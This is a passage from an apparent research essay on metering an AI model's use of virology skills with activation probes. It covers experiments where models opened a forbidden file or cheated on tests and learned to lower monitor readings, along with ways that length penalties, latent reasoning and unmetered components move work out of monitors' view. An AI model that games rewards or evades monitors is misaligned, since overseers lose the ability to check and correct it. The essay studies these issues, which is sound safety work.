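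Fel and colleagues report better results for penalties of this type. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reach a target number with arithmetic, and left the target in a file that they told the model not to open. With no penalty, the model went from opening the file in 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. Penalties based on a probe's score nearly eliminated this behavior. The original probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on permitted and forbidden actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when the gradient passed through the probe, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 when it did not. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

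The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A drop of 0.24 in the average score could move many answers below a billing threshold while leaving their ranking much the same. The tasks also differed. In the arithmetic task, the model could earn full reward honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Wong and colleagues' model could solve only about 20% of its programming problems before training, so it could pass most of them only by cheating. When the researchers made the problems easier, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%.

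A virology model is probably closer to the programming case. It cannot answer a hard question about viral replication without using virology, so if training penalizes a high monitor score, the model has no equally good way to answer that scores low.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Results like these bear on an old argument in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Critics think developers should never train on the signals they use to inspect a model. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The essay also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025.

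The critics' main concern is the loss of an independent check. Suppose a developer has one good lie detector, trains a model against it and sees the detected lies disappear. The model may have become honest, or the detector may have stopped working, and the developer can no longer use the detector to tell which. Researchers have deliberately trained models to lower monitor readings, including those of monitors not used in the training.

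Libon and colleagues argue that their results count against a complete ban. Training on outputs also uses an imperfect measure, since it rewards answers that look good to a judge, and a capable model might learn to look good without being good. A signal from inside the model could make that harder. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues work, accepts that simple versions of probe training teach a model to fool the probe. It suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing, and scoring answers with a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training cannot change. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach, although Fel and colleagues also published the cases where monitors failed.

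Whether separate tools are enough depends on how often they fail together. In most of the experiments above, a new linear probe trained on the same labelled examples recovered the signal. Fel and colleagues found an exception in the bird classifier when they removed the linear trace of the background at a middle layer and let training continue. The background information was still there, but in a form that a linear probe could barely detect. A refitted linear probe had an AUC of 0.59, while a non-linear one exceeded 0.98.

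Constantly refitting the probe also has a risk, because it pushes the model away from any direction that a new probe can find, instead of only the one that a frozen probe reads. With enough training, a linear probe might have nothing left to read. Libon and colleagues saw little sign of this in 50 updates, although some later layers became harder to read when they replaced the probe after every update. They leave open what would happen under stronger training, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters.

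So far the critics are right about monitors that nobody refits, but experiments with small models support the defenders' claim that a newly fitted probe usually works. A capability meter stays unchanged between inspections, so the critics' warning applies to it for most of the year.

### Whether a fee would reach the objective

A virology fee becomes part of training only if someone scores the model's answers during training, which the laboratory company may be unable to do. If the supplier runs the meter and sends a monthly total, the company gets twelve numbers a year, whereas Libon and colleagues scored 800 answers token by token in their harmfulness runs. A monthly total is enough to compare one finished model with another, but far too little to guide individual updates.

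If the company received a reading for every request, it could penalise high-scoring answers, as Wong and colleagues did. It could compute gradients only if it also had the probe's weights and ran the model itself. Keeping the probe secret therefore offers some protection, but customers could not check a disputed charge unless an independent arbiter examined the probe for them. It would be harder to keep the probe secret from a large developer that pays a public agency, because the meter would read activations on the developer's own computers.

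Even a developer with full access might never add the fee to its training objective. Ordinary training rewards correct or well-liked answers and ignores what they will later cost to run. The fee could still enter by accident if a developer trained a model to maximise the value of its work minus all running costs. Suppose a correct analysis is worth $2 to the company and each metered use of virology costs ten cents. One use reduces the reward by 5%, but an analysis that needs 30 uses costs $3 in fees and loses money even when it is correct.

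In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a penalty worth half the reward for a correct answer did not stop the cheating, and the models mostly incurred the penalty instead of learning to evade the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often but were associated with larger shifts in the models' activations. At the highest setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers, which kept the monitor's scores low. By analogy, a 5% fee would probably have little effect on how the model encodes virology, while a fee larger than the value of the work could lead to hidden use or to a model that no longer does the work. However, the link between the strength of the penalty and the shift in activations was weak (a correlation of magnitude 0.24), so even a small fee might change the encoding.

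The keeper's cheaper remedy is to refit the probe and reset its threshold after each release. Libon and colleagues' updated probes went through 50 rounds of adjustment between probe and model, far more than the 12 that monthly updates would bring in a year. At the end, a fresh probe could still separate harmful text from harmless text. The keeper's task would be harder in one respect, because the company would be training its model to stay good at virology throughout.

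Alternatively, the keeper could run the company's prompts and answers through an unchanged copy of the original model and charge according to that copy's activations. The company's training could then lower the reading only by changing the text. This meter would need an extra pass through a full model for every request, and it would miss any virology that the company's model used but that didn't show in its answer.

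## Choosing among finished models by their readings

A company that receives only a monthly total cannot train against the meter, but it can run several models and keep the one with the lowest bill. The laboratory company might compare fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines random details such as the order of the training examples. It might also compare checkpoints (copies saved at different points in one training run), training recipes or suppliers. It can do all this without access to the probe and without wanting to hide anything.

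Developers already use scores to choose among finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes picking from several final candidates as very common. The candidates tend to be about equally good overall but strong at different tasks, so a clear lead on one leaderboard can decide which one developers pick. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena's main leaderboard. Under a capability fee, developers would have one more number to compare.

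### Rejecting models that fail a test

Choosing among finished models may sound like a milder form of training pressure, but Matt MacDermott argues that the two work quite differently. His argument, which the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes up, concerns tests for misaligned models, meaning models whose goals differ from what their developers intended. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)

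Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce good models and that a test gives the right verdict on 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 lead to good models, of which 90 pass. The other 900 lead to bad models, of which 90 also pass. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being good. Finding it takes between five and six attempts on average.

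Suppose instead that the developer puts the test into the training objective, and that every bad model that fails is only a small change of weights away from a bad model that passes. Training will probably make that change. All 1,000 ideas then lead to models that pass, but only 100 of those models are good, so the chance of getting a good one is back to 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is MacDermott's estimate of what training would do. He compares the two methods to ways of looking for a French speaker. Most strangers who can translate a French sentence when stopped on the street speak French, but if the sentence is on a poster offering a prize, most people who translate it correctly will have looked up the answer.

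For a meter, a good model is one that does the company's work while using little virology. Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and the meter is right about 90% of the time for good and bad candidates alike. If a company rejects candidates until one gets a low bill, the chance that this model really uses little virology is only about half.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of candidates truly use little virology. If only 1% do, the share of low readings that are correct falls to 8%. If the company's work cannot be done with less virology, every low reading is false. The company would still get a low reading after ten attempts on average, because the meter wrongly gives one to one model in ten.

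### Objections to the argument

MacDermott's arithmetic treats each idea as independent, but one developer's ideas may succeed or fail together. The laboratory company's candidates share a starting model, most of their training data and staff. In the extreme case, all the candidates at one company in ten truly use little virology, none at the other nine do, and the meter still errs independently on each candidate. Every company that keeps trying eventually gets a low reading, so only 10% of the models they settle on truly use little virology.

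The number of rejected candidates affects how far a low reading can be trusted. A low reading on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being real, but the chance falls to 10% after one rejection and about 1% after two. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish the score of every model developers submit and limit how many each developer can test privately at once, for example to three. Whoever runs the meter could similarly require companies to disclose the readings of the models they rejected.

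Developers also learn from earlier scores by trying variations on the recipes that did well, and they usually want the best score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott accepts this, but he thinks ordinary model development is still closer to random retrying than to training, because overfitting to a held-out test is much less of a problem in practice. His view is supported by how little information these choices convey. Choosing one model out of 20 conveys about as much as the answers to four or five yes-or-no questions, and twelve monthly choices convey about as much as 52 answers, whereas training with a gradient adjusts every weight separately at every update.

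A published reply to MacDermott objects to the conclusion that testing afterwards always beats training on the test. It expresses the comparison in odds:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the test × (chance that a good model passes ÷ chance that a bad model passes)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before the test, and passing multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. Training on the test may reduce that multiplier to 1, but it may also produce more good models. If it raised their share from 10% to 60%, a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being good instead of 50%, even though the test had become useless. Another point in the reply is that rejecting models costs money. A developer that can afford only one large training run may have to accept whatever it gets, although a laboratory company could probably afford several small fine-tunes.

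The reply matters most for metering when someone keeps updating the probes during training. Models trained against a frozen probe still gave harmful answers, so there is little reason to expect a frozen virology meter to raise the share of models that truly use less virology.

MacDermott acknowledges that rejecting models that fail a test may achieve very little. If 1% of models are good and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Combining decent tests can help if their errors are independent, but a second virology probe with the same blind spots as the first would also give a low reading on the model the company chose.

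### How far the lowest reading falls

If the charge rises with a model's reading, instead of depending only on whether the model passes or fails, a company that wants to save money will choose the candidate with the lowest reading. Suppose the readings of 20 candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the highest of 20 random draws as 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average. The curve is symmetric, so the lowest reading is equally far below the mean, at 81.3 on average.

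Each reading is the sum of true use and the meter's error. If the two vary independently and by equal amounts, each has a standard deviation of 7.07, because their variances add up to the variance of the readings (7.07² + 7.07² = 10²). On average, half of the shortfall in a low reading then comes from lower true use and half from error. The model that reads 81.3 has a true use of about 90.7, so its bill falls by 19% while its use of virology falls by 9%.

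Now suppose that the company accepts only candidates that do virology equally well and use it equally often. True use is then 100 for all of them, and their readings differ only because of error. The lowest of the 20 readings is 86.8 on average, and error accounts for the whole gap between that and 100.

| Candidates | Lowest reading when use and error both vary | True use of that model | Lowest reading when true use is always 100 |
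|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.4 | 94.2 | 91.8 |
| 20 | 81.3 | 90.7 | 86.8 |
| 100 | 74.9 | 87.5 | 82.3 |

A buyer who checks that the cheaper model does the same work as well as the others, and relies on virology just as much, saves less than one who doesn't check. But none of that saving reflects less use of virology, because the check excludes the models that really do use less.

The expected lowest reading falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. Comparing 100 candidates instead of 5 takes twenty times as much work but only slightly more than doubles the fall. The expected lowest reading is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations below the mean, where n is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. Even with a million candidates that all had a true use of 100, it would be no lower than about 63. Training pressure has no such limit, because each update starts from where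 the last one stopped.

The saving grows slowly as candidates are added, which also limits how many are worth training just to lower the fee. For a developer that pays $1 million a year in fees, going from 20 candidates to 100 would save about another $45,000 a year, or $566 per extra candidate. The laboratory company pays at most $12,000 a year and would save about $7 per extra candidate, so it would compare only the models it had already trained for other reasons.

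All these figures depend on the spread of the meter's errors, which is an invented number. Doubling the spread would double the fall. Fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed may have almost the same error, so choosing among them could achieve little. Errors could vary much more between training recipes or suppliers, since one Mistral update halved a frozen probe's detection rate.

The bell curve also leaves out rare, extreme cases. If one candidate in 50 encoded virology in a way that the probe almost entirely missed, a company that tried 5 candidates would have a 10% chance of including such a model. The chance would be 33% with 20 candidates and 87% with 100, so a large search would matter far more than the table implies.

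### Lucky scores and lasting errors

Candidates' readings differ partly by chance, depending on which requests are used to test them. Suppose the meter would flag 90% of virology requests on every candidate in the long run, and the company tests each of 20 candidates on 200 such requests. The lowest result would be about 86% on average. If the company deployed that candidate, the meter would flag about 90% of its virology requests, so the company would not have gained any lasting hidden use.

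Singh, Nan and colleagues demonstrated this kind of luck by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that larger gap may also have been luck.

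Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which developers had tested 173 models. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%. To estimate how much of that was luck, the researchers repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the models again on each set, and compared each winner's score with its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling the result to the full set, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

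Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's first score was wrong by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. A company that compares readings can do the same by running its chosen model on fresh requests. More requests also reduce this kind of bias, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The laboratory company's 10,000 virology requests a month give a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points.

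A reading that stays low on fresh requests therefore reflects more than luck. The model may actually use virology less, or the probe may have a lasting mismatch with the way the model encodes it. Only the lasting errors in the earlier table would keep use hidden month after month, and scoring the model again with the same probe cannot reveal them.

### When customers do the choosing

Selection can also happen across a market without any developer comparing readings. If two suppliers offer equally good models and one has lower virology fees, customers may move to the cheaper one. A supplier could gain from a meter error it doesn't know about, and rivals could then copy its recipe because its model sells well.

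Choosing models by price favours low readings less when customers' other costs also vary between suppliers. Suppose that 20 suppliers offer equally good models. Ordinary running costs average $10,000 a month, with a standard deviation of $1,000. Virology fees average $1,000, with a standard deviation of $71 that comes entirely from meter error. A customer who chose the lowest fee would pay about $868 in fees, a false saving of 13%. One who chose the lowest total cost would pay about $991 in fees, a false saving of less than 1%, because differences in running costs would nearly always outweigh differences in fees.

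If running costs also had a standard deviation of only $71, the customer who chose the lowest total would pay about $907 in fees. Running costs may be that similar among fine-tunes of one model that run on the same hardware. But the meter's errors are also likely to be most alike for those fine-tunes, so there may be the least error to select for when the fee has the most influence on the choice. Differences in quality weaken selection further, since a laboratory would presumably pay an extra $100 a month for a model that made fewer mistakes about viral replication.

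### Complaints that go one way

Undercharges could build up even if nobody chose between models. Companies have a reason to report overcharges but not undercharges, so if the keeper corrects only reported errors, the undercharges will remain.

Suppose a meter should read 100, and each monthly update shifts its reading up or down by 5 points with equal probability. If nobody corrects the meter, or if its keeper corrects errors in both directions, the average reading stays at 100. If the company instead gets every overcharge corrected back to 100 and says nothing about undercharges, the average falls to 97.5 after one update, about 88 after a year and about 75 after four years. If the company could reverse every rise in its bill, including rises that only undid an earlier undercharge, the average would fall to 70 after a year.

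American health insurance provides a real case of one-sided correction, though insurers gain by raising the measure rather than lowering it. Under the Medicare Advantage programme, the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Insurers can review medical records to add diagnoses that doctors left out or remove ones submitted in error. *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that over 99% of the reviews it examined added diagnoses. Diagnoses that appeared only in these reviews led to an estimated $6.7 billion in payments for 2017. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* estimates $24 billion in additional payments for 2023.

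Many of the added diagnoses may have been correct, since doctors sometimes leave diagnoses out. But an even-handed search would surely have found that more than one in a hundred errors favoured the insurer. When the inspector general reported, the Medicare agency had not checked the added diagnoses against patients' records. The inspector general recommended that it do so, and still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

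The rules for ordinary commercial meters address this problem. NIST's *Handbook 44* (2025), which covers scales and other measuring devices in the US, requires any adjustment to bring errors "as close as practicable to zero value". Whoever adjusts a scale therefore cannot stop at whichever error within the permitted range suits its owner. A virology meter is harder to adjust, because a threshold that prevents more false charges also misses more chargeable requests. Still, after every complaint, the keeper could measure both kinds of error before changing anything.

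The claim that one-sided complaints would lower a capability meter's readings is an inference from who has a reason to report which errors, not an experimental finding. It also assumes that the meter's keeper gains nothing from higher bills.

A keeper could test the inference by running a fixed set of labelled requests before and after every adjustment. If correction is one-sided, most adjustments will lower the readings, and audits of randomly chosen months would find more undercharging than overcharging at companies that can dispute their bills. The mix would be more even at companies that cannot. If the keeper's own checks already catch most undercharges, neither pattern should appear.

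### Whether low readings are inherited

One round of selection lowers the reading once. Whether later rounds lower it further depends on how much of the chosen model's meter error its successors inherit.

Suppose again that all candidates have a true use of 100, and that in each generation the company picks the one with the lowest reading out of 20 and builds the next 20 from it. If none of the winner's error carries over, the winner reads about 87 in every generation. If half carries over, the winners read about 87, 80 and 77 in the first three generations and level off near 74. If all of it carries over, each generation lowers the reading by another 13 points, and the fifth winner reads about 34. These figures assume that the candidates' errors vary as much in later generations as in the first, but they may vary less when the candidates are repeated fine-tunes of one model.

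Fine-tuned models usually keep much of their parent's internal structure, so a company that fine-tunes last month's winner may well keep some of the error in that model's reading. A company that moves to a newly trained model probably starts with a new error, in either direction. Across a market, the error would persist only if the supplier that won customers built its next model from the old one, or if rivals copied the part of its recipe that caused the low reading.

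Refitting the probe on each new generation would remove most of an inherited error, provided whoever maintains it had good labelled examples. With a frozen probe, the size of the inherited error would have to be measured. The update experiments described earlier did not measure it because they did not build each generation from the model with the lowest reading. Researchers could do this with small open models. They would produce 20 fine-tunes per generation, keep the model with the lowest reading in one line and a randomly chosen model in another, and give both lines the same virology tasks. If, with each generation, the readings fell further below true use in the first line than in the second, selection would be accumulating hidden use.

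## Architecture choices that move skills out of the monitor's view

Candidate models can differ in design as well as training. To save money, a developer may shorten a model's written reasoning or hand part of its work to another program, and either change alters what a monitor can read. Most of the evidence on whether cost pressure accidentally weakens monitoring is about monitors that read text.

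### Shorter written reasoning

A second model can monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Every token of that reasoning costs money, so developers often train models with a length penalty. In one version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and correct answers earn more if they are shorter than the others. The reward does not depend on the monitor. Suppose the answers range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct answer is worth 1 point, and the penalty weight is 0.2. A correct answer then earns 1.1 points at 1,000 tokens, 1.0 at 2,000 and 0.9 at 3,000.

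In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that training for shorter reasoning usually weakened monitoring only slightly. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems under three kinds of pressure to shorten their reasoning. They then added a misleading sentence to 150 medical exam questions, such as a claim that most of the reader's colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A monitor read the reasoning and judged whether the sentence had changed the model's answer. The monitor was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it both detected influence and ruled it out, and its score fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. The harshest setting, a target of 512 tokens, lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.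 When the planted influence was the user's own opinions, the score fell by no more than 0.08 for any model, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter.

The losses tracked how much training had shortened each model's reasoning relative to its starting length, and length alone did not explain them. A heavily compressed Olmo model wrote more than a lightly compressed Qwen3-8B but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Under the harshest target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the misleading sentence. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the share that the monitor classified as ignoring the sentence rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument.

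Other experiments have had mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and others (2025) found no consistent effect on monitoring from a word-count penalty, but that Kaufmann and others (2026) found that penalising reasoning above a fixed length made it harder to monitor in toy tasks. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that Qwen3-4B took more shortcuts under a length penalty but showed no critically bad side effects.

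Shortening can also change how a model behaves. Lewis-Lim and colleagues repeatedly asked Olmo the same questions about whether patients had diabetes. The share of answers that matched its most common answer to each question fell from 99.4% to 83.5% under one length target. A cheaper model that is harder to monitor may therefore also be slightly worse, which makes it a weaker example of a model that keeps the same skill while getting a lower reading from the monitor.

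Developers can partly restore the clarity and completeness that reasoning loses when it is shortened. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and had another model rate it from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. The average rating on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its final output easier to predict, without using feedback from any monitor. This reversed 56% of the drop in rating and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it reversed only 24% of the drop and kept 73% of the savings. A developer interested only in running costs would have no reason to give up any of the savings.

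### What carries over to activation meters

Shorter written reasoning is less of a problem for a meter that reads activations, because a model can leave a step out of its text and still compute it. In the medical test, the misleading claim kept changing answers after the reasoning stopped mentioning it, so it must still have affected the activations, where a probe might have detected it.

The general mechanism does carry over. Training preserves what helps the model earn its reward, and other information that a monitor relies on can disappear even if nobody intends to remove it. Readable text and readable activations may also be linked. Anwar and colleagues took models whose reasoning they had not shortened and trained them to reason more informatively. Activation probes then became better at predicting unsafe behaviour.

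Shorter reasoning can also change a bill simply because the token counts change. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens on a request and 600 of them trigger a virology probe, while a shortened version writes 1,000 tokens and 400 trigger it. A fee per flagged token falls by a third. The reading on a meter that averages over the request rises from 20% to 40%, so the meter might start to charge for requests it used to miss. A flat fee for any request with at least one flagged token stays the same.

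A count of flagged tokens can't show whether the one-third fall is a real reduction or hidden use. The model may now need less virology to reach its answer, or it may do the same work in fewer, denser steps.

### Reasoning without visible text

A developer can save more by letting the model reason without writing out its steps. In latent reasoning, the model feeds an activation from its last layer back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token. A related design, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A text monitor cannot read these intermediate steps, but a probe might be able to.

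Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared the two kinds of reasoning in versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They added a hint to each question, a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer, and fine-tuned the models to rely on these hints. They then trained a probe on each model's activations at the answer to predict whether the hint had changed that answer. Each pair in the table gives the probe's AUC first on questions from the dataset used to train it, then on questions from a different dataset.

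| Type of reasoning | Maths accuracy without a hint | Probe AUC, maths | Probe AUC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Written | 59.5% | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI method | 54.4% | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT method | 54.5% | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 |

On mathematics, the probes worked nearly as well with latent reasoning as with written reasoning. On general questions, the probe for the CODI model was better than the one for written reasoning, but it lost that lead when the dataset changed, and the SIM-CoT probe fell almost to chance. Latent reasoning therefore does not necessarily hide a signal from a probe, but it may make the probe depend more on having the right training examples. Whoever runs the meter would need to train the probe on labelled requests like the ones customers send.

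These were small models that the researchers had taught to follow hints, which is very different from metering the use of virology skills. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extends the evidence to models of up to 8 billion parameters and reports that their latent steps carry meaningful content.

A meter can also miss a skill because of when it takes its readings. If a model runs a layer eight times before each token and the meter reads that layer only on the last pass, the meter misses seven chances to detect virology. An operator who knew about the loops could read every pass with a little more computing.

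### Evidence that such designs are in use

Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma, a model that does more of its work where a monitor can't see it. It starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, instead of writing one token after another. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured the model's opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of computation between points that a person can interpret. If the states between revisions count as unreadable, this chain is 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

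Those states were mostly readable. The researchers limited the information passed between revisions to tokens with more than a 3% probability, and the model did as well on their benchmarks as before. More than 85% of those tokens were the final words, nearby words or words closely related to them. Counting the states as readable reduces the ratio from 28.6 to 1.1. Text monitors also did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4.

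There were exceptions. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it. Someone who read only the finished answer would miss that step. Engels and colleagues also warn that their results depend on how Google built and trained this particular model.

The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a September report by The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model with an architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. A TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single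 worst development for AI security/safety to date". Sapient Intelligence, a smaller company, has put latent reasoning into production, according to TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* (2026).

Ordinary models are also doing more without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties, new architectures and this reduced reliance on written reasoning among the reasons monitoring may become harder.

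None of this shows that developers chose these designs to avoid monitors. Latent reasoning takes fewer steps, and no known capability fee gave anyone a reason to hide a skill. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a standard way to measure how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows, in support of a proposal that companies disclose this amount. Whoever runs a capability meter could also use these disclosures to decide where to place a probe.

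### Components that nobody meters

An AI system can also include models and tools that have no meter. Suppose the laboratory company's metered model plans experiments and passes the virology questions to a smaller open model on the company's own computers. The meter may now record little use of virology skills, although the system uses them as much as before. If the planning model instead looks up a genome in a database, it uses the skill less, so the fee has produced a real reduction even if the laboratory's research hasn't changed.

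The keeper can separate ordinary cost savings from the effect of the fee by comparing what the two arrangements would cost without it. Suppose a virology question costs 5 cents to run on the metered model, plus a 10-cent fee. If the smaller model answers it equally well for 3 cents, switching would save the company money even without the fee. If the smaller model costs 8 cents, switching saves money only because of the fee. The company would spend 3 cents more per question if there were no fee, but it spends 7 cents less with the fee in place. Above 15 cents, the company has no financial reason to switch.

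A switch at 8 cents is avoidance, but it isn't necessarily concealment, because the company may have told the keeper about the second model and the contract may allow it. It becomes concealment if the company hides that model or misstates what it does. Even a switch at 3 cents can involve concealment, so the cost comparison shows what the fee caused but not what anyone intended.

Dividing the work may also lower the probe's measurement less than the company expects, because the planning model has to read the smaller model's answer, and a probe can respond to text a model reads as well as text it writes. The contract would have to specify whether reading a virology answer counts as using the skill.

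Detection could be harder if the components exchange activations instead of text. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes two systems, LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache, that pass continuous representations between models. Anyone checking the traffic between such models would find no text to read, and a probe trained on ordinary requests might miss information passed this way.

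### Putting a skill behind a gate

Other designs would make a skill easier to meter by confining it to one part of the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a separate expert module for each sensitive subject. For example, when a user asks which features of a virus human antibodies recognise, the model activates its virology module as it begins to answer. A mechanism outside the model detects the activation and stops the answer if the user lacks the required authorisation, such as a biosafety certificate. A meter could count the same activations.

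Wybitul would build such a model by removing the sensitive knowledge from an existing one, then distilling the result into a new model with expert modules. Virology examples would update only the virology module, and the model would learn to activate that module only when needed. Someone who stopped the module from activating would escape the check but also lose the knowledge stored there. Wybitul describes the method as "entirely theoretical".

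Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since built part of it. Their paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced GRAM, which adds small modules alongside the main processing blocks of a language model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core does so only some of the time. In a model with 800 million parameters, they made separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training took no more compute than training an ordinary model, and the number of active parameters in the affected blocks rose by at most 10%. They tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters.

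The operator, not the model, switches GRAM's modules on or off, so the record shows who had access to a skill but not how much they used it. If the virology module stays on all day, a request to correct punctuation looks the same in the record as a hard question about viral replication. As with a separate biology endpoint, the company could not lower an access charge by changing how the model encodes virology, but the charge would be a poor measure of use.

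A gate works better when the core model has less ability in the gated subjects. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the model with the relevant modules off still predicted text in the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. Removing the labelled text from the training data and treating the rest as general text was less effective, since the resulting model matched an ordinary one at 85% of its training. Some of the remaining ability is probably general skill with language rather than knowledge of virology.

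Fine-tuning could also put virology back into the core. Models with a module removed resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens roughly as well as models that had never been trained on the subject, but Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more data. They also don't know how training a model to follow instructions would affect the separation. The laboratory company would be a hard case because it fine-tunes its model on biology.

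The share of specialised-subject batches that the core learns from could matter for a fee. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, that share was half. Raising it makes the model better at those subjects but less modular. A developer who raised it only to improve the model could move virology skills into the core, where they would remain available with the virology module switched off.

### Training a model to stay readable

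Another approach leaves the architecture of the finished model alone and trains it to keep chosen information readable. RECAP, the method behind Dingeto's experiments on drift, adds small linear predictors called heads during training. Each head reads an activation and tries to predict something about the text, such as whether a particular word has appeared. The training objective is

language-modelling loss + w × head loss

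where w sets how much readability matters. This is the reverse of a penalty on a monitor's score, because training now rewards the model for making the information easier to find.

Language-modelling loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, in units called nats. An increase of 0.01 nats means the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1% lower on average. On Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the loss by 0.010 nats. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true increase could be zero or several times the estimate. Newly trained probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for those words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP.

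With 512 words, the added loss rose to 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the average probability of the correct token by 13% to 18%. Those runs also gave the heads ten times as much weight, so the number of words may not explain the whole rise. In an earlier attempt, the heads learned to output "absent" for nearly every word, which gave a good training score but left new probes with nothing to detect. A keeper would therefore have to check readability with independent probes.

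The figure of 0.01 nats may not hold for a large commercial model. It might be lower, because a larger model has more room to keep information readable than Pythia-160M, which has 768 numbers in each activation. But nobody knows how many targets it would take to make the use of a skill such as virology readable, and the use of expert knowledge is much harder to label than the words that have appeared in a text.

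A 0.01-nat increase in loss also takes more compute to make up as models improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Making up 0.01 nats would then take about 7% more compute for a model with 1 nat left to remove, and about 40% more for a model with 0.2 nats left.

Readability also has to be maintained, because it fades when the model is trained further without the heads. Dingeto found that occasional maintenance took about a tenth as much computing as continuous maintenance. The laboratory company would have to include that maintenance in its own fine-tuning. Even then, a model could store readable information about virology in one place and do the actual work in another.

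### Which designs the fee would favour

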